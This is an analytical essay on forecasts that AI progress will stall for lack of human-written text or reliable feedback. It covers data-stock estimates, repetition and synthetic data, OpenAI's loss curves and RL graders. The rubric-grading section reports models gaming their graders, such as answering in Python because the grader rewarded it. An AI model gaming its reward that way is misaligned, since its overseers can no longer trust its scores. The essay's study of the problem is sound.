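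Leaving out open claims is as misleading as counting them as correct. In a hypothetical set of 20 requirement claims, 4 fail within five years of being made. Of the 16 survivors, 10 are recent, so we have watched only the other 6 for a further five years, during which 3 fail, bringing the total to 7. The failure rate is 7 out of 20, or 35%, if we count every open claim as correct, and 7 out of 7, or 100%, if we count only settled claims.

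Medical researchers face the same difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and their solution works here too. In the first five years, 16 of 20 claims survived, or 80%. In the next five, 3 of the 6 that we could watch survived, or 50%. The estimated chance of surviving ten years is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, so about 60% of claims fail within ten years. This assumes that the recent claims resemble the older ones and that researchers test them equally hard. Years of serious testing would be a better measure than calendar years, because a claim can last simply because nobody has tried to refute it.

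### Changing what the capability means

A third problem is that people can rescue a vague claim by redefining the capability. If a model answers questions about a story, a critic can say that real understanding involves something more. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined in their survey, since any definition would have favoured one side. That was reasonable for a survey of opinion, but two respondents who gave opposite answers might have expected the same behaviour from future models.

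Redefinition is sometimes legitimate. After Alexander won his bet, Marcus accepted the result in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* but denied that five prompts could show general mastery of combining elements. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. Marcus asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it made mistakes in all four attempts. Alexander answered that GPT-4o could also handle new prompts about as hard as the original five, though he had already reported that it failed on a harder prompt of his own.

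In 2022, before he knew the result, Marcus made the fair point that passing a test is not the same as having a general ability. Redefining an ability is more suspect when it happens only after a system has passed the old test. The opposite trick is to claim a general ability from a narrow test, or to relax the test, as Alexander did when he accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer.

One way to tell whether a revised claim is a clarification or an excuse is to check whether some result could prove it wrong. Marcus's revised claim passes this test. He found half a dozen clear failures in under an hour and predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. In April 2026 Willison (2026) posted a picture by a newer OpenAI model in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. A single success cannot settle Marcus's prediction, which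 is about how long a determined person needs to find a failure. Someone could test it by giving several people an hour each to look for failures and having strangers judge the pictures.

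## Forecasts that human-written text will run out

Pretraining uses trillions of words of text, and the amount developers use has grown much faster than the amount people write. A data-bottleneck forecast is a prediction that a shortage of some kind of training data will slow or stop AI progress. It combines an estimate of supply with a requirement claim, often unstated, that nothing else can replace the missing data. The supply estimate can be right even if the requirement claim is wrong.

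### Counting the text on the web

The most detailed forecast for text comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, which they largely rewrote in 2024. They worked at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. The 2024 calculation starts with Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes up about four bytes, so the index contains roughly

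250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

The middle estimate, allowing for the uncertainty in each number, was 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Not all of this text is worth training on. From filtering experiments, Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it without making the model much worse. But developers can train on the same text several times, and the researchers treated this as multiplying the supply by up to five. If a fifth of the text is usable and repetition triples its value, 510 trillion tokens become about 300 trillion. Epoch AI gives this figure for the effective stock, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

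The largest training sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues expected the effective stock to be around 400 trillion tokens by the time developers used it all. At the historical rate, a training set would reach that size in

ln(400/10) / ln 2.4 ≈ 4.2 years,

or in 2028. The full forecast averages this trend with a projection based on how much computing developers will be able to afford. A 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had found that a given amount of computing produces the best model when there are about 20 tokens of text for each parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a run of *C* operations should use

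*D* = √(20*C*/6)

tokens. A run of 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations would need about 408 trillion. The combined forecast also has a middle date of 2028, and an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

Because the amount of text used for training grows exponentially, a large error in the estimated stock of text changes the forecast date only slightly. Tripling the usable text would delay the shortage by about 15 months. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that including private messages and closed platforms such as Facebook could raise the total to three quadrillion tokens, which would delay the shortage by about a year and a half.

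The date when the text runs out depends on how developers train their models. A smaller model costs less to run, so a company with many customers may train one on extra text, which is called overtraining. With the same amount of computation, using five times as many tokens per parameter takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much text. Epoch AI calculated that this would bring the date forward to 2027. Overtraining by a factor of 100 would take ten times as much text and use up the stock by 2025.

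### Why the 2022 version failed

The original paper predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. It estimated the stock at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that good training text was roughly half web pages and half curated material such as books and scientific papers. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, 50% more than the estimated stock.

Two findings from 2023 explain most of the revision. Guilherme Penedo and colleagues showed that carefully filtered web text could produce better models than curated collections, which raised the estimate of the stock about fivefold. Other experiments showed that repeating text did little harm, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five. Together these changes raise it from 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion, close to the 2024 figure.

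The first version therefore failed partly because it assumed that good models needed a large share of curated text. That assumption lasted less than a year. The 2024 version drops it but still assumes that training sets will keep growing as they did before.

### Full use and the end of progress

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS conference that "we've achieved peak data and there'll be no more". He compared data to a fossil fuel, because there is only one internet, and said that pretraining as we know it would "unquestionably end". He suggested that agents, synthetic data (training data that a model or program produces) and more computation when a model answers might come next.

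Epoch AI also separates the claim that developers will use all the text from the claim that progress will then stop. Hoffmann and colleagues described pretraining loss with a formula of the form

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens, and the other letters are constants. *E* is the error that no model can avoid, because text is not fully predictable. If *D* can't grow, a developer can still reduce the middle term by making the model bigger. Epoch AI calculates that this could be worth as much as a hundredfold increase in computing under normal conditions. After that the last term dominates and progress levels off.

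The forecast of this plateau depends on nobody finding a substitute for new text, and Epoch AI expects developers to find one. In 2023, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would halt scaling. The people who have made the forecast most carefully therefore don't hold that progress strictly requires ever more human text.

Hiring people to write more text would be very expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

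### Reading the same text again

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured the value of repetition in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), using about 400 training runs with models of up to nine billion parameters. They looked for the amount of fresh text, *D*′, that would have produced an equally good model, and fitted this formula:

*D*′ = *U* + *UR*\*(1 − e<sup>−*R*/*R*\*</sup>).

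Here *U* is the number of different tokens and *R* is the number of repeats after the first pass. *R*\* sets how quickly repeats lose their value, and came out at about 15.4. A developer with 10 trillion tokens who goes through them four times makes three repeats, so

*D*′ = 10 + 10 × 15.4 × (1 − e<sup>−3/15.4</sup>) ≈ 37.3 trillion.

The model processes 40 trillion tokens and learns about as much as it would from 37 trillion fresh ones. The same formula gives much worse returns for further passes:

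| Passes through 10 trillion tokens | Tokens processed | Worth in fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 trillion | 37 trillion |
| 10 | 100 trillion | 78 trillion |
| 40 | 400 trillion | 152 trillion |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 164 trillion |

Villalobos and colleagues' limit of five times corresponds to between five and six passes.

Later experiments suggest that *R*\* depends on the training method. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues found that the usual approach of adding parameters and passes over the text eventually made models worse, because they began to memorise it. They prevented this by raising the penalty on large parameter values to about 30 times the usual setting, and also combined the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that, with unlimited computing, these methods would match the usual approach with about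 a fifth of the text. Their experiments used only 200 million tokens, far fewer than a frontier model is trained on.

Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) trained models to fill in words hidden at random instead of predicting the next word. Different words are hidden on each pass, so the same sentence becomes a new exercise, and the models kept benefiting from repetition for around 100 passes. This method takes more computing than next-word prediction, but developers would have computing to spare in a text shortage.

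Stricter filtering also requires more repetition. A developer who keeps only the best tenth of the web has to repeat that text ten times as often to get the same amount of training. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) cites a 2026 experiment in which dozens of passes through heavily filtered text did worse than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. With current methods, a small amount of excellent text therefore does not fully replace a large amount of ordinary text.

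### Text written by models

Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, which is close to their estimate of all the high-quality words in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Language models can therefore produce enough text for training, but a model that learns from another model's output also learns its mistakes.

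One of these mistakes is losing whatever is rare. Suppose one word in a thousand is "heron", and a model learns word frequencies from a sample of 1,000 words. The chance that "heron" never appears in the sample is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%. If it is missing, the model gives it a probability of zero and never writes it, so no later model trained on that output can recover it. Rare words and facts disappear one after another, and the text becomes more uniform.

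Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that language models degrade when trained on the output of earlier models, which they called model collapse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new copy on the previous one's output for several generations. Perplexity on the original text rose from about 20 to 28, meaning that a later model was as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 28 equally likely options instead of 20. By the ninth generation, the model continued a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in every round, the damage was minor.

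Replacing all the human text in each generation is an unusual thing to do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared it with adding each generation's output to everything collected so far. They proved a result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If *e* is the error of the first model, the error after *n* generations is

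- *ne* when new output replaces the old data, and
- *e*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) when it accumulates.

After ten generations, the error is ten times as large as in the first if each new batch of data replaces the earlier data, and 1.55 times as large if it is added to the earlier data. When data accumulates, the error can never exceed π²/6, or about 1.64, times its first-generation size, because the newest batch makes up only 1/*i* of the data in generation *i* and its errors have less and less effect. In experiments, language models also did not collapse as long as the original text stayed in the collection.

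Gerstgrasser and colleagues' theorem on accumulating data is a good answer to the fear that AI-written web pages will ruin future models, since accumulation keeps the human text. It does not show that synthetic text can replace new human text, because in the theorem synthetic data never improves the model and accumulation can at best limit the harm.

Synthetic data can improve a model only if it adds something the model did not already get from its training text. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can provide this, because the proofs and programs that pass are better than the model's average output. Epoch AI wrote in 2024 that these two fields were the only ones where synthetic data reliably helped.

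Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, found a way to get more out of ordinary text without a check on correctness. Standard pretraining teaches a model how the words within a document are related, but makes little use of the relations between documents. Their method pairs similar documents from the same collection, trains a model to write one member of a pair from the other, and uses that model to write a large amount of new text. They then train on both the original and the new text. Training this way worked better than repeating the original collection, and gave a substantial part of the improvement that 20 times as much unique text would have given. Since the new text was derived entirely from the fixed collection, ordinary pretraining had evidently left some of the collection's information unused.

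### Better text or better models

Patel and Han tried to measure how much of the progress in pretraining came from data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose an openly published training recipe and text collection, then trained small models on combinations of the two. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At the largest budget, 10<sup>19</sup> operations, the 2025 text let a model reach a given score with 12.0 times less computing than the 2019 text. The 2025 recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain over the 2019 recipe. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent.

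The experiment does not test whether progress depends on a growing supply of text. By Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, a run of 10<sup>19</sup> operations needs only about six billion tokens, and the 2019 collection already had about nine billion. The supply of text therefore hardly limited these models, and most of the 12-fold gain must have come from the quality of the text. Better filtering lets developers get more out of a limited supply, though it also discards some of the text.

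The gain may be smaller for big models. Patel and Han point out that a small network has little spare capacity, so a developer has to choose its text carefully, whereas a big one may be able to learn from messy text without much harm. The experiment leaves out another benefit of better recipes, many of which made huge training runs possible. Recent collections may also look better than they are, because some developers designed their filters to pick text that raises benchmark scores.

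Patel and Han write that if synthetic data turned out to be a poor substitute for new human text, the main source of pretraining progress would stall, because there is a limit to how much better anyone can filter a fixed collection. They say they have no particular reason to expect this. They also repeat a suggestion from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI systems could speed up the work of improving text collections, because it mostly consists of trying different mixtures and testing the results.

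### OpenAI's losses since 2022

Until late 2026, outsiders could only guess whether pretraining was still improving at the leading companies. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, this loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token in a test text.

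According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

The fall was very uneven. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, and that steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. Cotra and Denain (2026) derived METR's sevenfold figure in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* by fitting two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*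 (2026) reports that the ratio could be anywhere from four to ten, depending on how one fits the lines.

We would expect a flat stretch like this if OpenAI had run short of text, and Sutskever gave his talk in the middle of it. But the stretch ended without a new source of text on the scale of the internet. If "peak data" meant that OpenAI's pretraining could not get much better after 2024, the claim was wrong.

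### Three explanations for the sudden fall

In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI was catching up after two years of failed attempts to scale up pretraining. A model from around March 2026 combined the research from that whole period, and OpenAI had computing power available for several larger runs within months. On this view, the ratio of seven compares an unusually slow period with an unusually fast one. A straight line from 0.99 in 2022 to 0.76 in 2026 would fall by about 0.06 a year, less than half the recent rate.

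Anthropic's figures give this explanation some support. Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Both companies had access to much the same public web, so a shortage of text should have flattened Anthropic's loss too. Problems with OpenAI's own training runs are a more likely cause of its flat period.

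The shape of the curve could also come partly from how OpenAI measured it. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, raised this possibility, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts it. One concern is that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict. If tokens became 10% longer on the test text and the model predicted that text equally well, its loss per token would rise by 10%, from 0.91 to 1.00. If uncorrected, such a change could hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the early line too flat. It would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed its tokens again.

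The loss was measured on a small sample of code from OpenAI's own codebase, which the company had kept out of training. A developer can make a model better at predicting code by adding more code to the training mixture, which Raschka mentions as one of the unexciting ways to improve pretraining. A fall in this loss therefore need not mean a similar fall for novels or news articles. Code is also among the easiest kinds of text to generate and check automatically, so a shortage of human writing should matter least for code.

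METR has found no matching acceleration in two broad indexes of model capabilities, according to Techkoll. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long chain of output tokens, which improves their scores on the indexes but does not affect the loss.

### What Kaplan added

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and pointed out that pretraining loss leaves out the later stage of RL. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of his examples, with scores on a general index of capability:

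| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss on text prediction, but their capability scores differed by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but was less capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with similar losses scored 130, 133 and 140. A company that ran out of text could evidently keep improving its models for some time, as OpenAI did while its models' loss was flat.

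Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has contributed most to recent gains in capability, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations needs about 18 trillion tokens under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule. Overtraining by a factor of 100, which Patel and Han give as the upper end for frontier models, would raise this to about 180 trillion, still below Epoch AI's estimate of the stock of text. These models may therefore never have come close to using all of it. The calculation is rough because better algorithms may have changed the best ratio of text to parameters since the rule was published in 2022.

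Kaplan's account is compatible with Patel and Han's if much of what he calls algorithmic progress consists of choosing and preparing text better. The loss figures can't show whether it does, because a lower loss could come from human text that a company had not used before, more passes through old text, synthetic data or a better training method. New human text would mean that the shortage has yet to arrive, while the other causes would mean that developers have found ways around it. Each company also tests its models on its own code, so only the slopes of the loss figures can be usefully compared between companies.

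Raschka would like OpenAI to plot its losses against training computation instead of dates. To study a text shortage, outsiders would also need to know how many unique human-written tokens each model was trained on, how many passes it made over them, and what share of its training text was synthetic. A company could test more directly whether further progress requires more human text by freezing its collection at its 2024 size and continuing to increase everything else. If the loss kept falling on many kinds of new human writing, and not only on code, the supply of fresh text would not be limiting pretraining at that scale.

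## Forecasts that feedback will run short

Reinforcement learning works only if something scores the learner's attempts, so a shortage of reliable scores could slow AI progress even while text remains plentiful. In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei predicted that AI would advance fastest on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Mechanize, a company that sells training tasks, expected that AI companies would have to invest heavily in carefully built practice material. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton argued that systems trained on human text would need long experience of their own to improve much further.

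### Tasks that are easy to check

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (July 2025), Wei set out what he called verifier's law, which holds that the easier it is to check answers to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training is easiest when everyone agrees on what a good answer is, and a check takes seconds, works on many answers at once, makes few mistakes and can rank answers as well as pass or fail them. A sudoku is hard to solve and easy to check, whereas anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is healthy.

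A model trained with RL gets few useful corrections if the scores for its attempts arrive slowly or are often wrong. In December 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described RL with verifiable rewards as the major new stage of language-model training that year.

Wei's law is about how easy it is to train an AI on a task. A stronger version says that RL will improve AI only at tasks that can be checked automatically. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*, one participant argued that feedback from experiments and proofs would not make an AI good at the conceptual side of science "unless one gets lucky". The stronger version was already false as a general rule before 2025. RL had made InstructGPT better at answering ordinary requests. No program could check those answers, so the training used a reward model that imitated human rankings.

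Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or a set of tests. In *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026), for example, the author asked 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment in which two programs debate which digit an image shows, before a judge that sees only six pixels. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed. But the author also scored the attempts against a list of 14 requirements, and those scores had been rising since GPT-3.5.

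A list like this can make an otherwise untrainable task trainable. Suppose four attempts meet 3, 5, 5 and 7 of the requirements. All four fail, so a pass-or-fail reward gives DeepSeek's update rule no signal. If the reward is the number of requirements met, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is √2, so the best attempt has an advantage of 2/√2, or about +1.41. The author could write the list because the experiment already existed, but nobody has such a list for research not yet done.

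Wei's claim, like the working assumption that a Go program should start from human games, is about efficiency. But AlphaGo Zero could do without those games because the rules still determined who had won, and a task with no reliable check lacks that signal.

### Grading by rubric

Developers can extend RL to such tasks by having a model grade the answers against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. For a medical question, one criterion might be that the answer warns against combining two drugs. The reward can be

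*r* = Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ,

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of criterion *i*, and *c*ᵢ is 1 if the grading model thinks the answer meets it and 0 otherwise.

The danger lies in bad answers that the grader accepts. Suppose a grader passes every good answer and 5% of bad ones. If a tenth of the model's answers are good, the share of passing answers that are good is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 69%.

If only one answer in a hundred is good, the share of accepted answers that are good falls to 17%, so most of the reward goes to mistakes. A grader that works well on easy tasks can therefore be nearly useless on hard ones. RL then makes this worse by teaching the model to produce more of whatever the grader wrongly accepts.

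Models have exploited their graders in practice. Kuba and colleagues' model learned to answer most requests in Python because its grader gave such answers high scores, and DeepSeek avoided learned graders when training R1-Zero because it feared similar exploits. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers, and they report that models gaming their graders was a top concern. Developers can repair a grader after they notice an exploit, but that takes repeated work.

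Automatic checks also miss some flaws. According to *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, METR found that many code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark, are not good enough for a project to accept. The difference between checkable and uncheckable tasks is therefore one of degree.

### What carries over from checkable tasks

A shortage of checks would matter less if training on mathematics also improved a model's judgement elsewhere. Sutton doubts that it does. In Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he said, "We're not seeing transfer anywhere." He argued that the usual training method finds a solution to the problems a network has seen, but when several solutions fit, it doesn't favour one that also works on new problems, so researchers have to adjust the system by hand until it generalises well.

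Patel replied that language models had progressed from simple sums to olympiad problems. Sutton answered that nobody really knows what the models had already seen, because they were trained on so much data. Patel then said that coding models were getting better at choosing designs that developers like, although many other designs would also have worked. Sutton again credited the people who adjust the models.

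A cleaner test trains a model on one subject and measures it on others. In July 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues trained copies of the model Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. RL also improved the model's performance in other subjects, whereas training it to imitate solutions often damaged its general abilities. This counts against Sutton's sweeping statement, but the test questions in the other subjects had known answers. Transfer to work that only people can judge is harder to measure, because measuring it requires a reliable grader.

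Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers indirect evidence from released models. It examined four measures, including a general capability index, an index of mathematics tests, and METR's time horizon, which is roughly how long a person needs for a task that a model completes half the time. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and checked which best predicted the later ones. Progress had sped up on all three of the measures named here. A pair of straight lines described the results best, one for reasoning models and one for other models, and the reasoning models improved two to three times as fast.

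The fourth measure, WeirdML, gives models unusual machine-learning problems and allows them only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. A single straight line fitted its results best, so models kept improving at a constant rate.

WeirdML is checkable, since a program measures how accurately the submitted code classifies examples, so its results don't support the claim that RL helps only with checkable tasks. Epoch AI suggests the results arose because companies have not aimed their RL at tasks done under such tight limits. If so, progress depends on which tasks a model practises as well as on whether they can be checked. The evidence is thin, however, because WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. Epoch AI also warns that the three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, and that reasoning models differ from earlier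 ones in more than their RL training.

### The price of practice environments

A practice environment combines a task, a place to carry it out and a grader. For example, an agent might practise ordering food on a copy of a delivery website while a program checks whether it ordered the right meal. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* predicted that within about a year, AI companies would prefer a few high-quality tasks to many cheap ones and spend "a surprisingly large amount of money" on each. In *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, an interview published by Sequoia Capital, Mercor described a similar move from low-paid crowdworkers to engineers, lawyers and doctors who build environments, though both companies would profit if this is true.

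Sources that do not sell environments confirm that spending is high. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* counts more than 35 companies that build them. An environment that copies a website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds, which implies spending of several million dollars. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Such spending shows that companies find environments useful, but does not rule out a cheaper substitute.

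Mechanize's argument depends on the cost of computing. A blog post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that a model might make 100 to 1,000 attempts at a hard programming task, at 10 cents to a dollar each, for a total of $10 to $1,000. A reader objected that 10,000 attempts was more realistic, which would raise the total to between $1,000 and $10,000. If the reader is right, a company that saves a few hundred dollars on a task may waste far more on training if the task is bad.

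AI systems can also write environments. *The Training Grounds* (2026) reports that one such system, AutoEnv, writes them for about $4 each, one five-thousandth of the price of a copied website. The two products are hardly equivalent, and Mechanize expects mass-produced tasks to be less varied and to give weaker rewards. Someone could test this by training two copies of a model on equal total budgets, one with cheap tasks and the other with expensive ones.

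The closest precedent is ImageNet, whose labels were also expensive and seemed essential until networks learned good features without them. When a network predicts a hidden part of a photograph, its prediction can be checked against the original. But when an agent orders a meal on a copied website, someone has to specify what counts as the right order before the result can be checked. Models that set their own problems avoid some of this work, though they have tended to stop improving without outside material.

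There is better evidence that developers can use less human grading. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, to behave better. The winning approach used about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets. The resulting model scored 65% on a test of ten kinds of bad behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. Meta, by contrast, had used over 1.4 million human comparisons to train Llama 2-Chat. The early version of Opus had already received some training in good behaviour, so this result resembles the earlier cases in which a small amount of data drew out what a model had learned.

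### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitating people alone "likely cannot" produce superhuman ability in many important fields. They say that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that could improve a strong system. They also argue that when people rate an answer without seeing its consequences, a system cannot learn a strategy that the raters undervalue.

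In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton propose that agents learn continually, over months or years, from the results of their actions. A health assistant's reward might combine a user's sleep and resting heart rate, and a language tutor's might come from exam results. They cite AlphaProof as a system that went beyond its human data, saying it started from around 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more.

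Silver and Sutton also imagine training an agent on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago. They write that it might explain physical events in terms of spirits, and that an agent trained on the ideas of 300 years ago would use Newton's physics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world, and Silver and Sutton think an AI system must do the same. Their argument is strongest for facts that nobody has yet observed, because text can carry the results of experiments other people have already done. Recordings similarly let V-JEPA 2 learn from the movements of a robot arm it had never controlled.

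In his interview with Patel, Sutton went further and rejected language models as a starting point. He said that they predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world, and that they have no goal that would make one answer better than another. Patel objected that RL gives a model goals, such as solving an olympiad problem. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because the consequences of assumptions can be calculated, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. He accepted that a system could in principle start with human knowledge and then learn from experience, but said that in practice researchers who start this way get locked into relying on human knowledge.

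The mathematical results of late 2026 count against that last point, because models that began with human text proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades. The results are compatible with the joint paper, which allows a small amount of human data to guide a large amount of independent learning. RL on checkable problems probably contributed to the proofs. It is a form of experience, although it consists of many short episodes rather than the continuous stream that Silver and Sutton describe.

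AlphaGo Zero is the obvious precedent for Silver and Sutton's position, but it could play millions of games in a few days. A health assistant has to wait months to find out whether its advice worked, and it cannot return the patient to an earlier state to try different advice. Some measured rewards can also be exploited. A tutor rewarded for exam results might teach only what is on the exam, which is why Silver and Sutton suggest letting users correct the reward as they go.

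Sutton has a better argument for learning on the job. He told Patel that the world is too big for anyone to teach a system in advance what a particular client or colleague likes. General training can't supply such facts, just as it can't supply which side of the road people drive on in a particular place. But the missing facts may be few. The cooperative agent in Overcooked adjusted to each new partner during the game, and a language model can keep notes. Neither has to change its network to do so, let alone train for a lifetime.

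### Judging research proposals

Choosing which research to pursue is a hard skill to train, because a project can take months and its value may stay unclear for years. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could at least predict what experts prefer. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher felt strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale.

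The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's favourite 60% of the time. Scores from other researchers agreed with the labels an estimated 77% of the time. None of the other 18 models did clearly better than chance.

Even 60% is weak evidence of skill. If 19 models guessed at random on 92 pairs, each score would have a standard error of √(0.25/92), or 5.2 percentage points, and we would expect the best model to score about 60%. However, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and showed a similar rise when it scored proposals one at a time, so it may have had some real ability.

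Baig and colleagues found two biases in the models' judgements. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. If developers used such a model as a grader, RL might teach another model to restate the question persuasively instead of proposing better research.

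Human experts were not a reliable signal either. Before discussion and filtering, they agreed on only 53% of pairs. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently identifies it with probability *p*. Two researchers then agree with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Agreement of 53% implies that each is right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 77% implies about 87%. So even a perfect judge would match the final labels only about 87% of the time. The test also measures agreement with experts rather than whether the research would succeed. A model that judged research better than the experts would therefore lose points where it disagreed with them, as Silver and Sutton's argument about human raters predicts.

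A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on LessWrong objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models could not search the web. More time might raise both scores.

In Tartu, Sisask and colleagues similarly could not write a reward for giving way properly, so they suggested using human driving data instead. Expert preferences could in principle teach research judgement in the same way. But drivers mostly agree about who has priority, while the expert researchers agreed barely more often than chance until they had talked and set aside the cases they were unsure about.

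### Research with a score to improve

AI agents do much better at research when they have a score to aim at. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten well-studied failures to fix in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to requests designed to get round safety training. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them, with about half an hour of training per attempt. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

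The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results.

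The comparison favours the agents, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge. The people had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of two points, the highest score would be about five points too high.

Success also depended on the quality of the scores. When the agents worked on only one test per failure, their improvements did not carry over to other tests, so the researchers used three to five. A separate check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but it could miss a drop of about ten points. For all ten failures, the models' scores for following precise instructions fell after the winning method was applied, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases.

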